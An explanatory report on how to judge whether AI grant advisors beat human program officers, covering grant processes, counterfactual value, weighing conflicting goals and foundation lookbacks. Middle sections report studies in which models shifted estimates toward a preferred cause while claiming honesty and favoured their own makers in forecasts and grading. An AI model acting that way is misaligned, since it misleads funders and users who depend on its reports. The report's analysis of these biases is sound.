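# Judging whether an AI grant advisor is better than human program officers when results take decades

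## How grants are chosen and what it means for an advisor to be better

A grant is money that a funder gives for a stated purpose and does not expect back. Charitable foundations, public research agencies and individual donors make grants for purposes such as medical research, vaccination, farm animal welfare and policy work. Most receive more reasonable requests than they can fund, so they have to choose. At foundations, this is mainly the job of program officers, who investigate applications and recommend which to fund. Public research agencies rely more on peer review, in which outside researchers score each proposal and a panel uses the scores to rank the proposals.

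Some funders now use AI for part of this work. An "AI grant advisor" is any AI system that scores, ranks, researches or recommends grants, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Whether such a system gives better advice than a program officer depends on what the grants achieve, which may take decades to show, and on what would have happened without them, which nobody observes.

### One grant from application to renewal

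A call for proposals from CRANE (2026), a British network for cybersecurity research, is a small example of the whole process. The University of Oxford leads the network with £6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), according to *Cybersecurity network to make the UK safer and more resilient*, published by the EPSRC's parent body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). In June 2026 CRANE offered about £580,000 in grants of up to £50,000, each for a pilot project lasting at most nine months.

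CRANE made some of the choices before any application arrived by drawing the call's topics from its own study of technology trends. A program officer at a foundation similarly picks the problems worth funding, notices what nobody is working on, and often asks a particular person to apply. A contest between advisors can easily miss this early influence, because an advisor that only ranks applications cannot recommend a project that nobody proposed.

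Applicants to CRANE first sent a short expression of interest, then a proposal of up to 4,000 words with a budget and letters confirming any outside commitments the project depended on. At this stage, officers answer questions, discourage people who have no chance and help others fix weak plans. Someone then screens the applications, checking that the applicant is eligible (CRANE required membership of the network and a post at an eligible research organisation) and that the project fits the call. At a busy foundation, an officer may also reject most applications after a quick reading. Mistaken rejections at this stage leave almost no evidence, because funders follow up the projects they funded and usually hear nothing more about the rest.

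Investigating applications takes the most work. CRANE planned to recruit reviewers from its own membership and gave them seven criteria, including novelty, deliverability, the importance of the security threat and value for money. A program officer often also interviews the applicant, calls people who know the work, looks at the accounts and makes a rough estimate of what the money would achieve. Much of the information the officer needs isn't in the application. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), written by the team behind a public database of AI safety projects, says that a funder can't tell whether an organisation still needs money without emailing it, and that experienced grantmakers' opinions stay in private conversations.

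CRANE's award panel then ranks the applications by quality, sets aside any that are not fundable and considers the balance of topics. It can recommend partial funding or revisions as well as a yes or no. A program officer writes a recommendation and defends it to a team lead or a board. The recommended grant may differ from the request. For example, it may offer half the sum, last two years instead of three, or require the group to hire a statistician. So an officer partly designs the options as well as choosing among them.

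After funding starts, CRANE's grant holders send a brief monthly update and a final report, followed by a yearly questionnaire on impact for up to five years. The last quarterly payment depends on the agreed deliverables. Officers read such reports, agree to changes of plan, sometimes catch a failing project in time, and decide whether to renew the grant. CRANE's pilots were too short for renewal decisions, but applicants had to explain what would come after them, such as a larger research programme with other public funding. By the time a foundation grant comes up for renewal, the officer knows the grantee far better than any newcomer could, but is in the awkward position of judging a grant they recommended.

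### Where AI now enters

Funders have turned to AI largely because applications have outgrown the supply of people to read them. Applications to 12 funders around the world rose by 57% between the launch of ChatGPT and late 2025, according to *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI). Researchers turn down nine out of ten requests from UKRI to review a proposal, according to a personal communication cited in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026).

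Even so, most funders don't let AI judge the merit of proposals. In March 2026, DORA, an organisation that promotes fairer research assessment, brought together more than 40 representatives of funders. Most of the funders prohibited AI in scientific triage, the early sorting of proposals by quality, while several used it for administrative jobs such as matching proposals to reviewers.

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona is an exception. Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer describe its pilot, in which an algorithm identified immature biomedical proposals before peer review and suggested their removal to a human overseer. According to *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals*, the foundation then decided to apply the method systematically, with added safeguards. In the process Sandström and Thelwall describe, two human experts quickly read the proposals that the model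 scores lowest. If both experts also judge a proposal weak, the foundation rejects it. Otherwise, the proposal rejoins the others for a full review, which consists of three detailed expert reports.

In one round described in *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the system flagged 122 of 714 applications. Human readers reinstated 46 of those, more than a third, and the foundation rejected the remaining 76. Of the 638 proposals that went on to full review, 34 won funding. If the 76 had been as good as the rest, about four of them would have won awards. The actual loss was probably smaller, because two experts had also thought them weak. Rejecting 76 proposals early spares reviewers about 228 detailed reports, but checking 122 flags takes 244 quick readings, which fits Sandström and Thelwall's description of the reduction in reviewing as small.

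On 25 September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that the CRANE network had used AI to reject half of the proposals before a person looked at them. CRANE's call had warned applicants that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals", which arguably allowed for a first sift by machine. But the call had also promised that reviewers would answer for their reviews and that the award panel would make the final ranking, and the panel could not rank proposals the AI had already rejected. CRANE also had no human readers checking the AI's rejections, like those in Barcelona who overturned more than a third of the model's flags. Academics objected, and by 5 October CRANE had committed to reviewing all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to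 be reassessed* (2026).

UKRI itself has been more cautious. In September it announced eight changes to grant assessment, which Salmon (2026) discusses one by one in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*. The changes include AI-assisted assessment and triage by UKRI's own staff, alongside a pledge to keep human judgement central to funding decisions. UKRI is also working with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland on desk rejection, in which a funder's staff turn down a proposal without sending it to outside reviewers.

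At Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, staff use AI for research and drafting, but people still make the grant decisions. *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster, 2026) describes Grant Copilot, an add-on to Anthropic's model Claude that Abhi Kumar of the farm animal welfare team built, with instructions and commands for each step of a grant. An officer can use it to have many AI agents gather information about an applicant in parallel, to have Claude draft the write-up, and to prepare for the team lead's questions.

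A colleague, Dylan Matthews, built a web application that turns a grant idea into a back-of-the-envelope calculation of cost-effectiveness. Such calculations typically multiply the number of people or animals a project might reach by the benefit to each and the chance of success, then divide by the cost. Any of these inputs can be badly wrong, and Webster writes that a grant investigator has to review the result. Webster also warns that AI tools still get confused or lack context, and that they can make people feel faster when they are only producing more text.

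In 2025 Manifund, an online platform through which donors fund charitable projects, introduced Manival, a tool that scores grant proposals. The user first chooses criteria, such as the expertise of the project's leaders or the strength of its theory of change (the chain of steps by which a grant is expected to lead to its final goal). For each criterion, an AI search tool searches the web and returns a score with reasons. A language model then combines these into an overall evaluation, with a score from 0 to 10. Different donors can use different criteria, and one of Manifund's experiments simulated the judgement of a particular grantmaker. Manival's makers mainly hoped to flag promising projects for a closer look, and did not want donors to just defer to the score. That caution was sensible, because when one early user tried the tool on a familiar applicant, it deducted points for missing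 information about the team even though plenty was available.

These systems have different purposes. La Caixa's system learned from past successful applications, so it looks for proposals that resemble earlier winners. Grant Copilot saves an officer's time, and Manival applies the criteria its user enters. Any of them might lead to better grants, but performing its immediate task well does not show that it has.

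### What a grant is worth

A funder that wants better grants needs a definition of the value of one. Let Y stand for the outcome that the funder cares about: lives saved, say, or years of animal suffering avoided. Each application has two possible outcomes, one in the world where this funder pays and one in the world where it does not. The value of the grant is the difference between them:

value = Y(funded) − Y(not funded)

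The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant. The applicants might still have done the project with other money, on a smaller scale or two years later, or they might have given up and done something else useful. Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have occurred without this funder's money, and it can be far smaller than the whole outcome.

Suppose a funder has £50,000 left and two applications for that sum. Project A would produce 100 units of benefit, but there is a 90% chance that another funder would pay for it anyway. Project B would produce 60 units, and no other funder would pay for it.

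| | Benefit with this grant | Expected benefit without it | Value of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Project B | 60 | 0 | 60 |

An advisor that ranks projects by how well they will turn out picks A, while one that ranks grants by their value picks B and does six times as much good with the same money. Ten years later, a visitor would still find A flourishing and B only respectable, and might well wrongly conclude that the first advisor was better.

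The example leaves out what the other funder could do with its £50,000 if this funder pays for A. Suppose the other funder's next-best project would yield 30 units. There is a 90% chance that the grant to A frees the money for that project, which adds 27 units and brings the grant's value to 37, so B is still the better choice. If the next-best project were worth more than about 56 units, A would be better. The right choice therefore depends on the other funder's plans, which neither application describes. A program officer may be able to learn them with a phone call. Whether an AI grant advisor can learn them depends on what information the funder has let it access. Manival's makers did list the chance of funding from elsewhere among the things they hoped to estimate.

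The comparison of advisors follows from the value of single grants. Give both advisors the same applications and the same budget, let each choose a set of grants that the budget can cover, and add up the values in each set:

$$V(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \big[\,Y_i(\text{funded}) - Y_i(\text{not funded})\,\big]$$

S is the set of grants an advisor picks, and i runs over the grants in it. The better advisor picks the set with the higher total. Grants that both advisors would make add the same amount to each total, so the difference comes only from the contested applications, which one advisor would fund and the other would not. If an AI system and an officer each choose twelve grants and agree on nine, the difference between their totals depends only on the other three grants each chose. An AI grant advisor can therefore agree with officers most of the time and still be much better or much worse.

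Adding up the values of individual grants is a slight simplification, because grants interact. Two teams that solve the same problem are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, while a laboratory and the supplier it depends on may be worth more.

In fields where most of the benefit comes from rare successes, "better" has to mean better on average over many rounds, because luck can decide the result of any single round. Suppose each of one advisor's picks has a 2% chance of being a great success, and each of another's has a 4% chance. In a round of ten grants, the first advisor will find no great success about 82% of the time, and the second about 66% of the time.

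### What stands between a funder and the answer

Delay is the obvious obstacle. CRANE's pilot projects end between April and June 2027, and its yearly questionnaires may run into 2032. That is a long time by the standards of research funding, but a short one for ideas that need further research, a product and a market before they make any computer network safer. CRANE undertook to keep a record of its decision-making until March 2030. If it discards the record then, the last answers about impact will arrive after the evidence of who or what recommended each project is gone.

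Waiting doesn't supply the missing counterfactual, because each application is either funded or not. Y(not funded) stays unknown for a funded project, and Y(funded) stays unknown for a rejected one. Funders also seldom record Y(not funded) for rejected projects, a gap that statisticians call selective labels. An AI grant advisor gets no credit for its best recommendations if they are among the rejected applications.

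Which advisor is better can also depend on what Y measures. Funders often want several things at once, such as scientific novelty, fairness between applicants and a spread of grants across regions, and each advisor can do better on a different one.

All of this applies equally to human advisors, and foundations have always lived with it. AI adds another difficulty because developers replace their models within months. In May 2026, Webster's job at Coefficient Giving had existed for only a few months, and much of Webster's staff guide to AI tools was already out of date. Research on grant assessment lags in the same way. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) appeared in September 2026 but used Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, which had come out in the first half of 2025. The lag is partly due to confidentiality. Sandström and Thelwall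 expect funders to need models that they can run on their own machines, and these are seldom the newest or the largest.

An outcome that appears after twenty years would test a model retired long before. Program officers also change and leave, but one with a twenty-year record may still be working, and a foundation can ask whether to trust that person's judgement on the next grant. With AI, the procedure around the model outlasts the model itself, including what information it receives, which questions it must answer and who checks the result. A funder could keep an old model with public weights and run it again in 2046, but would be unlikely to want its advice by then. Evidence is useful only if it arrives while the model is still in use or also applies to its successors.

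### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether AI is better than program officers may have any of three contests in mind.

One comparison is between an AI alone and an officer alone. It matters in practice because CRANE's first procedure rejected half of its applicants based on an AI assessment. A fair test has to specify whether the officer can interview applicants and call their former colleagues or sees only the application, and whether the AI is an agent that can search the web or write to the applicant or a model that reads 4,000 words and returns a score.

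Another comparison is between an officer who has AI and one who does not. This is the relevant comparison for Coefficient Giving, and its result does not follow from the first. A model that is worse than the officer overall can still help by catching things the officer misses. A better model may add nothing if the officer overrules it when it is right, and it can do harm if the officer investigates less because its draft reads well. The evidence from inside the organisation so far concerns speed. Damon Binder, a researcher on its biosecurity team, reports working five to ten times faster with teams of AI agents, according to Webster. An officer who saved that much time could investigate each grant more deeply or just process more grants, and these two uses of the time might have quite different effects on the value of the grants.

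The remaining question is whether AI can deliver equal quality at lower cost, and it is probably the one that matters most to funders under pressure. UKRI wants a sharp reduction in processing times by 2031, as Salmon notes, and the grantmaking.ai team wants to get from application to decision in weeks, where large funders take months. Speed can raise the value of a grant, since some research becomes less valuable while applicants wait. Savings can also pay for more grants. If a funder with £10 million a year spends £800,000 of it on assessment and AI halves that cost, the money for grants rises from £9.2 million to £9.6 million. The funder then comes out ahead as long as each pound does at least 96% as much good as before. Showing that an advisor meets this standard would require detecting a 4% loss in a quantity that nobody can observe directly, which takes far more evidence than showing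 that one advisor is twice as good as another.

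## Comparing advisors when the funder's goals conflict

Even a perfect record of what every grant achieved might not show which advisor is better. Suppose a foundation wants to prevent deaths in the next few years, fund research that may help far more people in thirty years, treat regions fairly, give local people control over the money, and keep the reputation that lets it work with governments. An AI grant advisor might put most of the budget into one populous region with good clinics, where each pound saves the most lives. The officers might spread the money more widely and let village committees decide how to spend part of it. If the AI's choices save 200 more lives and the officers' choices leave 25 more committees in charge of their own budgets, the foundation still has to decide how much local control is worth in lives, which no outcome study can determine.

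A funder that compares advisors only on results so far gives no weight to long-run research, because that research has not produced results yet. The funder probably doesn't intend this.

### The weight at which the answer changes

Suppose the foundation scores each portfolio from 0 to 100 on two of its goals.

| | Health | Community control |
|---|---|---|
| AI's portfolio | 80 | 40 |
| Officers' portfolio | 60 | 65 |

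Let w be the weight on health and 1 − w the weight on community control. The totals are:

AI: 80w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 40w

Officers: 60w + 65(1 − w) = 65 − 5w

The AI's portfolio is better when 40 + 40w is greater than 65 − 5w, where w is the weight on health. This happens when w is above 25/45, or about 0.56. With equal weights, the officers' portfolio scores 62.5 and the AI's scores 60. With a weight of 0.7 on health, the AI's portfolio scores 68 and the officers' scores 61.5.

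One portfolio dominates another if it is better on every goal. If the officers had scored 35 on community control, the AI's portfolio would dominate theirs, and the foundation would not need to argue about weights. Dominance is rarer with more goals. If two advisors are equally likely to be ahead on each of five independent goals, one of them will lead on all five only one time in sixteen.

When neither advisor dominates, a funder can still check how sensitive the choice is to the weights. If every board member would put the weight on health somewhere between 0.65 and 0.8, the AI is the better choice for all of them, and they don't need to agree on a figure. If their weights run from 0.4 to 0.7, the choice depends on whose values the board adopts. Factual errors in the scores can also change the choice. If the AI's portfolio really deserves 70 on health, the break-even weight rises from 0.56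 to 25/35, or about 0.71, and a board that chose the AI using a weight of 0.65 picked the wrong advisor.

Weights mean little until the board knows what a point stands for. Suppose a point of health is ten lives and a point of community control is one committee in charge of its budget, which matches the 200 lives and 25 committees above. Equal weights then imply that one committee's control is worth ten lives, and the break-even weight implies that it is worth eight. A board that would vote for "equal weights" because they sound neutral might object to either figure, so it is better to ask about lives and committees than about percentages.

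Some goals are better expressed as minimum requirements. If the foundation requires a score of at least 50 for community control, the AI's portfolio fails however many lives it saves. It would then be sensible to give the AI the requirement and let it choose again, since an advisor that predicts well may have lost only because nobody included the requirement in its instructions.

### Errors of fact and differences of value

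When an AI and an officer disagree about a grant, they may expect different results, or they may expect the same results and value them differently. A funder can find out which by asking each advisor for a separate prediction on each goal, such as how many deaths the grant will prevent by 2030 and how likely a local committee is to control the budget in three years. The funder then applies its own weights to both sets of predictions. If the predictions match but the recommendations still differ, the advisors disagree about values. If the predictions differ, later results can show who was closer, at least for the grants that go ahead.

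In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to medical triage. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. From the answers, they calculated how many times more weight the model gave to avoiding a missed emergency than to avoiding an unnecessary referral. If that ratio is r, a consistent advisor refers the patient whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + r). A ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a ratio of 10 gives about 9%.

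An earlier evaluation found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48% of emergencies. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, was nonetheless good at telling which cases were more urgent. When Yamin and colleagues told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in needless referrals. Much of the failure therefore arose because the model hadn't been told how to weigh the two errors. This doesn't explain all of it, because the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's own probability estimates would have allowed at the same rate of needless referrals.

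Two grantmakers have separated fact from value in a similar way. GiveWell, an American organisation directing donations to cost-effective programmes in global health and development, and Coefficient Giving each estimated the cost-effectiveness of a sample of the other's grants. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that its estimates for GiveWell's grants averaged 1.11 times GiveWell's own. On Coefficient Giving's grants, which include more long shots in policy and research, the two teams' estimates differed about threefold. Coefficient Giving weighted both teams' views equally and settled on a conversion factor of 1.6.

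It treats the difference in values separately, giving health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does. About 77% of the benefit from GiveWell's grants comes through health, so this difference raises their value by only about 19%, while the differing judgements about evidence raise it by 60%. Although the two organisations have openly different values, most of their disagreement was about what grants achieve. I expect many disputes between officers and an AI to look similar, though nobody has yet measured this.

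### How funders state their trade-offs

GiveWell (2025) publishes its trade-offs as "moral weights", numbers that put different benefits on one scale. Doubling one person's consumption for a year is worth 1 unit. Preventing a year of life lost to disability is worth 2.3, preventing a newborn's death 84, and preventing a five-year-old's death 134. A researcher multiplies each expected benefit by its weight and adds up the results. For example, preventing the deaths of 100 one-year-olds, at 127 each, is worth 12,700 units.

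GiveWell also gives an example of how one weight can decide which programme looks better. It rates a life-saving programme at 10 times the value of giving cash and a programme to raise incomes at 6 times. Doubling the weight on consumption raises the income programme to 12, and it raises the life-saving programme to 12 as well, because children who survive in better health earn more later. The life-saving programme is therefore better at any weight below double the present one, and an advisor whose weight was even slightly above that would recommend the income programme instead.

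GiveWell calls its present approach unsatisfactory, and asking the people it serves has not resolved the problem. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes a 2025 study in which about a quarter of respondents in Kenya said that no number of extra cash transfers would make them choose cash over saving one more child's life. They may have meant this, or they may have been rejecting the question. Either way, their answers don't give a funder a number to use in a formula.

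Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four "worldviews", or sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. They centre on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals as well as people. Someone who gives animal suffering even a little weight may rank work on factory farming far above global health. More data would not resolve their disagreement with someone who gives it no weight and so thinks the work worthless. Coefficient Giving therefore divides its money according to how credible it finds each worldview, without a precise formula, rather than trying to put all its goals on one scale. It accepts that the result won't be the best by any single standard.

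A funder like this can compare advisors within each worldview's budget, using that worldview's measure. It might find that an AI chooses better global health grants than program officers do but worse animal welfare grants, and it would not need to combine the two results.

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, points out that fixed budgets imply different relative values from one year to the next. Suppose the last £1,000 in the health budget buys 10 units of benefit this year and 20 next year, while the last £1,000 in the animal budget buys 100 units this year and 50 next year. Moving £1,000 from health to animals this year, and the same sum back next year, gains 10 units for health and 50 for animals. Because both causes gain, an advisor that can spot such trades could help even a funder with no agreed weights, but only if the funder lets it look across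 budgets.

### What a formula leaves out

Many grantmakers distrust explicit weights. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, defends relying on common sense in a conversation quoted in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*: "I just trust philosophy a little bit less." An experienced officer may know that a clinic's director will leave if the ministry takes over, or that one large grant would split a small field into rivals. Thelwall and colleagues note that a research panel may similarly fund equal numbers of qualitative and quantitative projects for the health of a discipline, a consideration that scores for individual proposals cannot capture.

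Much of this knowledge is factual, though, and belongs in the predictions. If the director is likely to leave, the officer should predict that the grant will save fewer lives. Other knowledge points to a goal the funder forgot to list and can add. In a podcast recorded in June 2025, Julie Faller of GiveWell said that respected people in the field kept suggesting that GiveWell undervalued income, and that Faller had the same intuition. GiveWell responded by setting a lower bar for programmes that raise incomes, chosen to suit a donor who gives income gains twice the weight they have in GiveWell's standard model.

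Sometimes an officer is sure that a grant is wrong but can't say why. The funder can record such objections and see how the grants turn out. If it demanded a reason every time, officers would probably stop mentioning some good hunches.

### The values that language models bring

An AI grant advisor without instructions about values still has to make trade-offs, and researchers have found quite different defaults in different settings. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 medical dilemmas in which both options were defensible. All the models put justice ahead of the patient's benefit or wishes, and they mostly treated justice as equal shares, with little regard for who was sickest. In contrast, the *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had 20 models distribute tasks within a simulated community, and most accepted severe inequality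 to raise total output.

Framing may explain part of the contrast. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested favoured justice when a committee was deciding, but moved towards the patient's benefit when a clinician decided and towards the patient's wishes when the patient did. A funder that opens its prompt with "you are a member of our grants committee" may therefore change which values the model favours, as well as its tone. Personas can also have large effects. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), the small model Phi-4 judged proportional divisions fair every time by default, but only 3% of the time when given a description of a selfish persona. Gemma 3 judged them fair 35% of the time without such a description.

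Other defaults are more stable. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. On average, people whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more than people who had brought it on themselves. People who had brought it on themselves received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause, such as drinking, who had taken no steps to change. These gaps were several times larger than those between racial groups, and they resemble the judgements people make in public surveys. A charity for people with addictions would presumably want to know about them before using such a model to rank requests.

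Models can also fail to show how close a decision is. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that, unlike people, models choosing between kidney patients rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to toss a coin. Further training on a few examples often improved this.

In an informal test, *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026) asked ten model set-ups where they would give money. Eight put global health first, and only three mentioned animal welfare. Many answers drew on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good. But the wording of the question matters. *Answer engine optimisation* (2026), another informal test, scored chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 for agreement with evidence-based charity recommendations. The average was 4.3 for a question about the best charities in the world and 1.3 for one about how to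 help animals, which mostly produced advice about pets and wildlife.

### Whether models follow the weights they are given

Unsuitable defaults matter less if a model will use the funder's weights instead. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues gave models cost ratios from 0.1 to 100 and calculated the ratio implied by each model's decisions. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed the instructions closely over most of the range. The implied ratios for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Those for GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek models with none barely changed.

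A grant portfolio may involve five goals at once, while triage involves one trade-off between two kinds of error, so a funder should run its own check. It can give the advisor the same applications twice, with a weight on health of 0.3 and then 0.8, and see whether the recommendations shift as much as the advisor's own predictions imply. It is safer to ask the advisor only for predictions and do the weighting in a spreadsheet.

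Even that arrangement can fail, because a model's values can affect its predictions. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt described a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. With no bias, half the estimates would fall on each side. About 90% fell on the side that helped the good cause for the most affected models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million spots to 36 million, just below the threshold of 40 million, while insisting that it was being honest.

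A funder can reduce this risk by asking for predictions in a session that leaves out the weights and any mention of a funding decision. Some risk remains, because a description of a malaria programme makes it obvious which answer would help a good cause.

### AI makers' priorities and officers' own

A few companies make most of the leading models, so those companies' priorities could in principle influence where many funders' money goes. There is some evidence that models can be biased towards their own maker. Betley and colleagues tested how models answered a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their maker. GPT models had no such bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

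In another of their tests, which is closer to grant assessment, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled as coming from different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT's, and OpenAI's agent did the opposite on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's. A funder considering a grant to a group that campaigns for or against an AI company would be wise to use another company's model, or at least to compare the two models' assessments.

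The evidence that AI companies steer their models towards particular causes is weaker. In *The AIs seem like EAs*, Claude leaned towards effective altruism no more strongly than ChatGPT or Gemini, which suggests that the leaning came from their shared training text. Grok was the exception, emphasizing space exploration and the search for truth, in line with the mission of its maker, xAI, and ranking global health fourth. A shared leaning could still matter more than a deliberate one, because funders using different companies' models would all neglect the same causes.

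Officers have preferences too. In early 2019, when GiveWell relied on its staff's values, it weighted an adult's life at 85 and a child's at 48. A survey that year of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya found that they valued young children's lives much more highly than adults'. GiveWell's staff had thought hard about the question, but IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes them as distant in many ways from the experience of poverty. The weights also changed from year to year as staff joined and left. Coefficient Giving's staff guess that they are mildly biased towards their in-house work, so they give GiveWell slightly more than their calculations suggest.

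A funder can estimate the weights implied by officers' past recommendations the same way it does for an AI, if the officers wrote down their predictions at the time. The AI is easier to test because it can assess the same application fifty times with one detail changed and no memory of the earlier versions, whereas an officer would notice the repetition by the second version. But a popular model's preferences may affect grants at hundreds of foundations at once, rather than at one foundation as an officer's do.

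## What foundations learn by reviewing their past grants

A funder that wants to know whether an AI grant advisor is better than its program officers needs a record of how well the officers have done. Nearly all funders review their past grants in some way, but few learn much about their officers' judgement from it, because they rarely compare what happened with what the officer expected.

### How foundations usually evaluate

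In the survey behind Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *Learning and Evaluation* (2025), 96% of grantmakers said they had evaluated their work at least occasionally between 2022 and 2024, up from 77% in the 2017 survey. Almost all used the results in reports to their boards, and 93% used them to plan or revise programmes.

Beer, Lopez and colleagues (2020) surveyed 161 American and Canadian foundations in 2019 for *Benchmarking Foundation Evaluation Practices 2020*, most of which gave away at least $10 million a year. The median foundation had only one evaluator for almost 16 program staff, compared with one for every ten in 2015. Foundations shared their findings mainly with their own staff, chief executives and boards. Yet the biggest difficulty they reported was getting meaningful insights for the foundation itself, and 57% of respondents rated their senior managers only poor or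 fair at visibly using evaluations in decisions. Foundations may share more widely now. In the 2025 survey, 85% of grantmakers passed findings to other grantmakers, though that figure counts any sharing at all.

The easiest evidence to get is the grantee's final report, which describes what the grantee did with the money. Its author usually hopes for another grant, and so has a reason to make the results look good. Many funders also require grantees to evaluate their own work, and 38% of those funders pay nothing extra for it, according to Grantmakers for Effective Organizations.

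A theory-of-change evaluation is more thorough, because the evaluator looks for evidence on each step between the grant and its goal. For a vaccination grant, the steps might be that the charity offers parents money, parents bring their children to a clinic, nurses vaccinate the children, and fewer children die. Evaluators usually find plenty of evidence about the early steps but little about the last one.

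Contribution analysis adds a search for rival explanations. If vaccination rates rose, the evaluator asks whether a government campaign or a new road could explain the increase, then builds a case for or against the grant having made a difference. The result is a reasoned judgment that the grant probably helped, but seldom an estimate of how much. Evaluators using any of these methods also interview grantees, who know things that reports leave out but may give favorable answers because the foundation is paying for the interview.

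All these methods assess the project. Suppose one officer predicted that a grant would vaccinate 10,000 children, another predicted 3,000, and the project vaccinated 5,000. The evaluation would be the same in both cases, although the first officer overestimated and the second underestimated. Judging the officers requires comparing their predictions with the result. In GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), chief executive Elie Hassenfeld said he believes that systematic comparisons of this kind are extremely rare among grantmakers.

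### GiveWell's lookbacks

GiveWell published its first two retrospective reviews, which it calls "lookbacks", in July 2025. Before it makes a grant, it builds a model that combines the cost of reaching each person, the share of people who would have gone without the programme, and the effect on their risk of death. Two or three years later, staff update the inputs with newer data where they have any, and rerun the calculation. The revised number of deaths averted is therefore still an estimate.

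| Programme | Expected | Revised | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: payments for vaccination, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | Cost per child halved |
| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | Less deficiency, and more children already had supplements |
| Evidence Action: chlorine dispensers, East Africa and Malawi | About 5 million users | About 2 million | Few households used the chlorine |
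| Against Malaria Foundation: nets, Democratic Republic of Congo | Child mortality cut by about 25% | About the same | |
| Results for Development: pneumonia treatment, Tanzania | 5 times the value of giving cash | 9 times | Clinics stocked the medicine more often |

New Incentives pays parents in northern Nigeria small sums to bring infants for routine vaccinations. According to GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, the charity's first $17 million grant averted nearly twice as many deaths as expected because the cost per enrolled child fell from about $40 to about $20. At $40 each, $17 million enrols 425,000 children, and at $20 it enrols 850,000. The estimates imply about 10 deaths averted per 1,000 children in the original forecast and about 9 in the revised one, so the whole gain came from the lower cost per child. GiveWell had no new trial evidence on how many lives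 each enrolment saves and still relied on a trial that ended in 2020.

Whether the officers deserve credit for the gain depends on why the price fell. GiveWell names three causes: fixed costs spread over more children, savings made by the charity, and a fall in the Nigerian currency. A good officer might have foreseen the effect of spreading fixed costs, but the currency's fall was mostly luck, and GiveWell had not worked out how much each cause contributed. Enrolments also overstate the number of children enrolled. In the first version of GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on New Incentives, staff estimated that about 11% of enrolments in 2023 were repeats, up from 5% in 2020.

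Twelve days after publication, GiveWell found and publicly corrected a spreadsheet error in its estimate of the deaths averted by its full $120 million of funding for New Incentives. The estimate rose from about 27,000 to about 45,000, a change almost as large as the one caused by the halving of costs. Most funders would not have had the chance to make such a correction, since they publish no such figures.

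Newer data from Nigeria suggested that the vitamin A grant had achieved less than GiveWell expected, because fewer children lacked vitamin A than it had thought and more of them would have received supplements without the campaigns. No site visit would have revealed this, since a grantee can deliver every capsule on time and still achieve a fifth of what the funder expected if the program officer misjudged what would have happened without the grant. GiveWell remains highly uncertain about the revised figure because its information on deficiency is still poor.

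### The monitoring that missed two-thirds of the problem

Evidence Action installs chlorine dispensers beside wells and springs in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. People collecting water turn a valve to add a dose to their container. GiveWell recommended a grant of up to $64.7 million in January 2022, expecting 55% of people with access to a dispenser to drink chlorinated water.

By the end of 2023 the grant looked like a success. Evidence Action's monitoring showed a rate of 56%. Evidence Action was running 52,758 dispensers, slightly more than planned, and had spent 8% less than budgeted. On those figures, it was reaching 9% more people than GiveWell had forecast.

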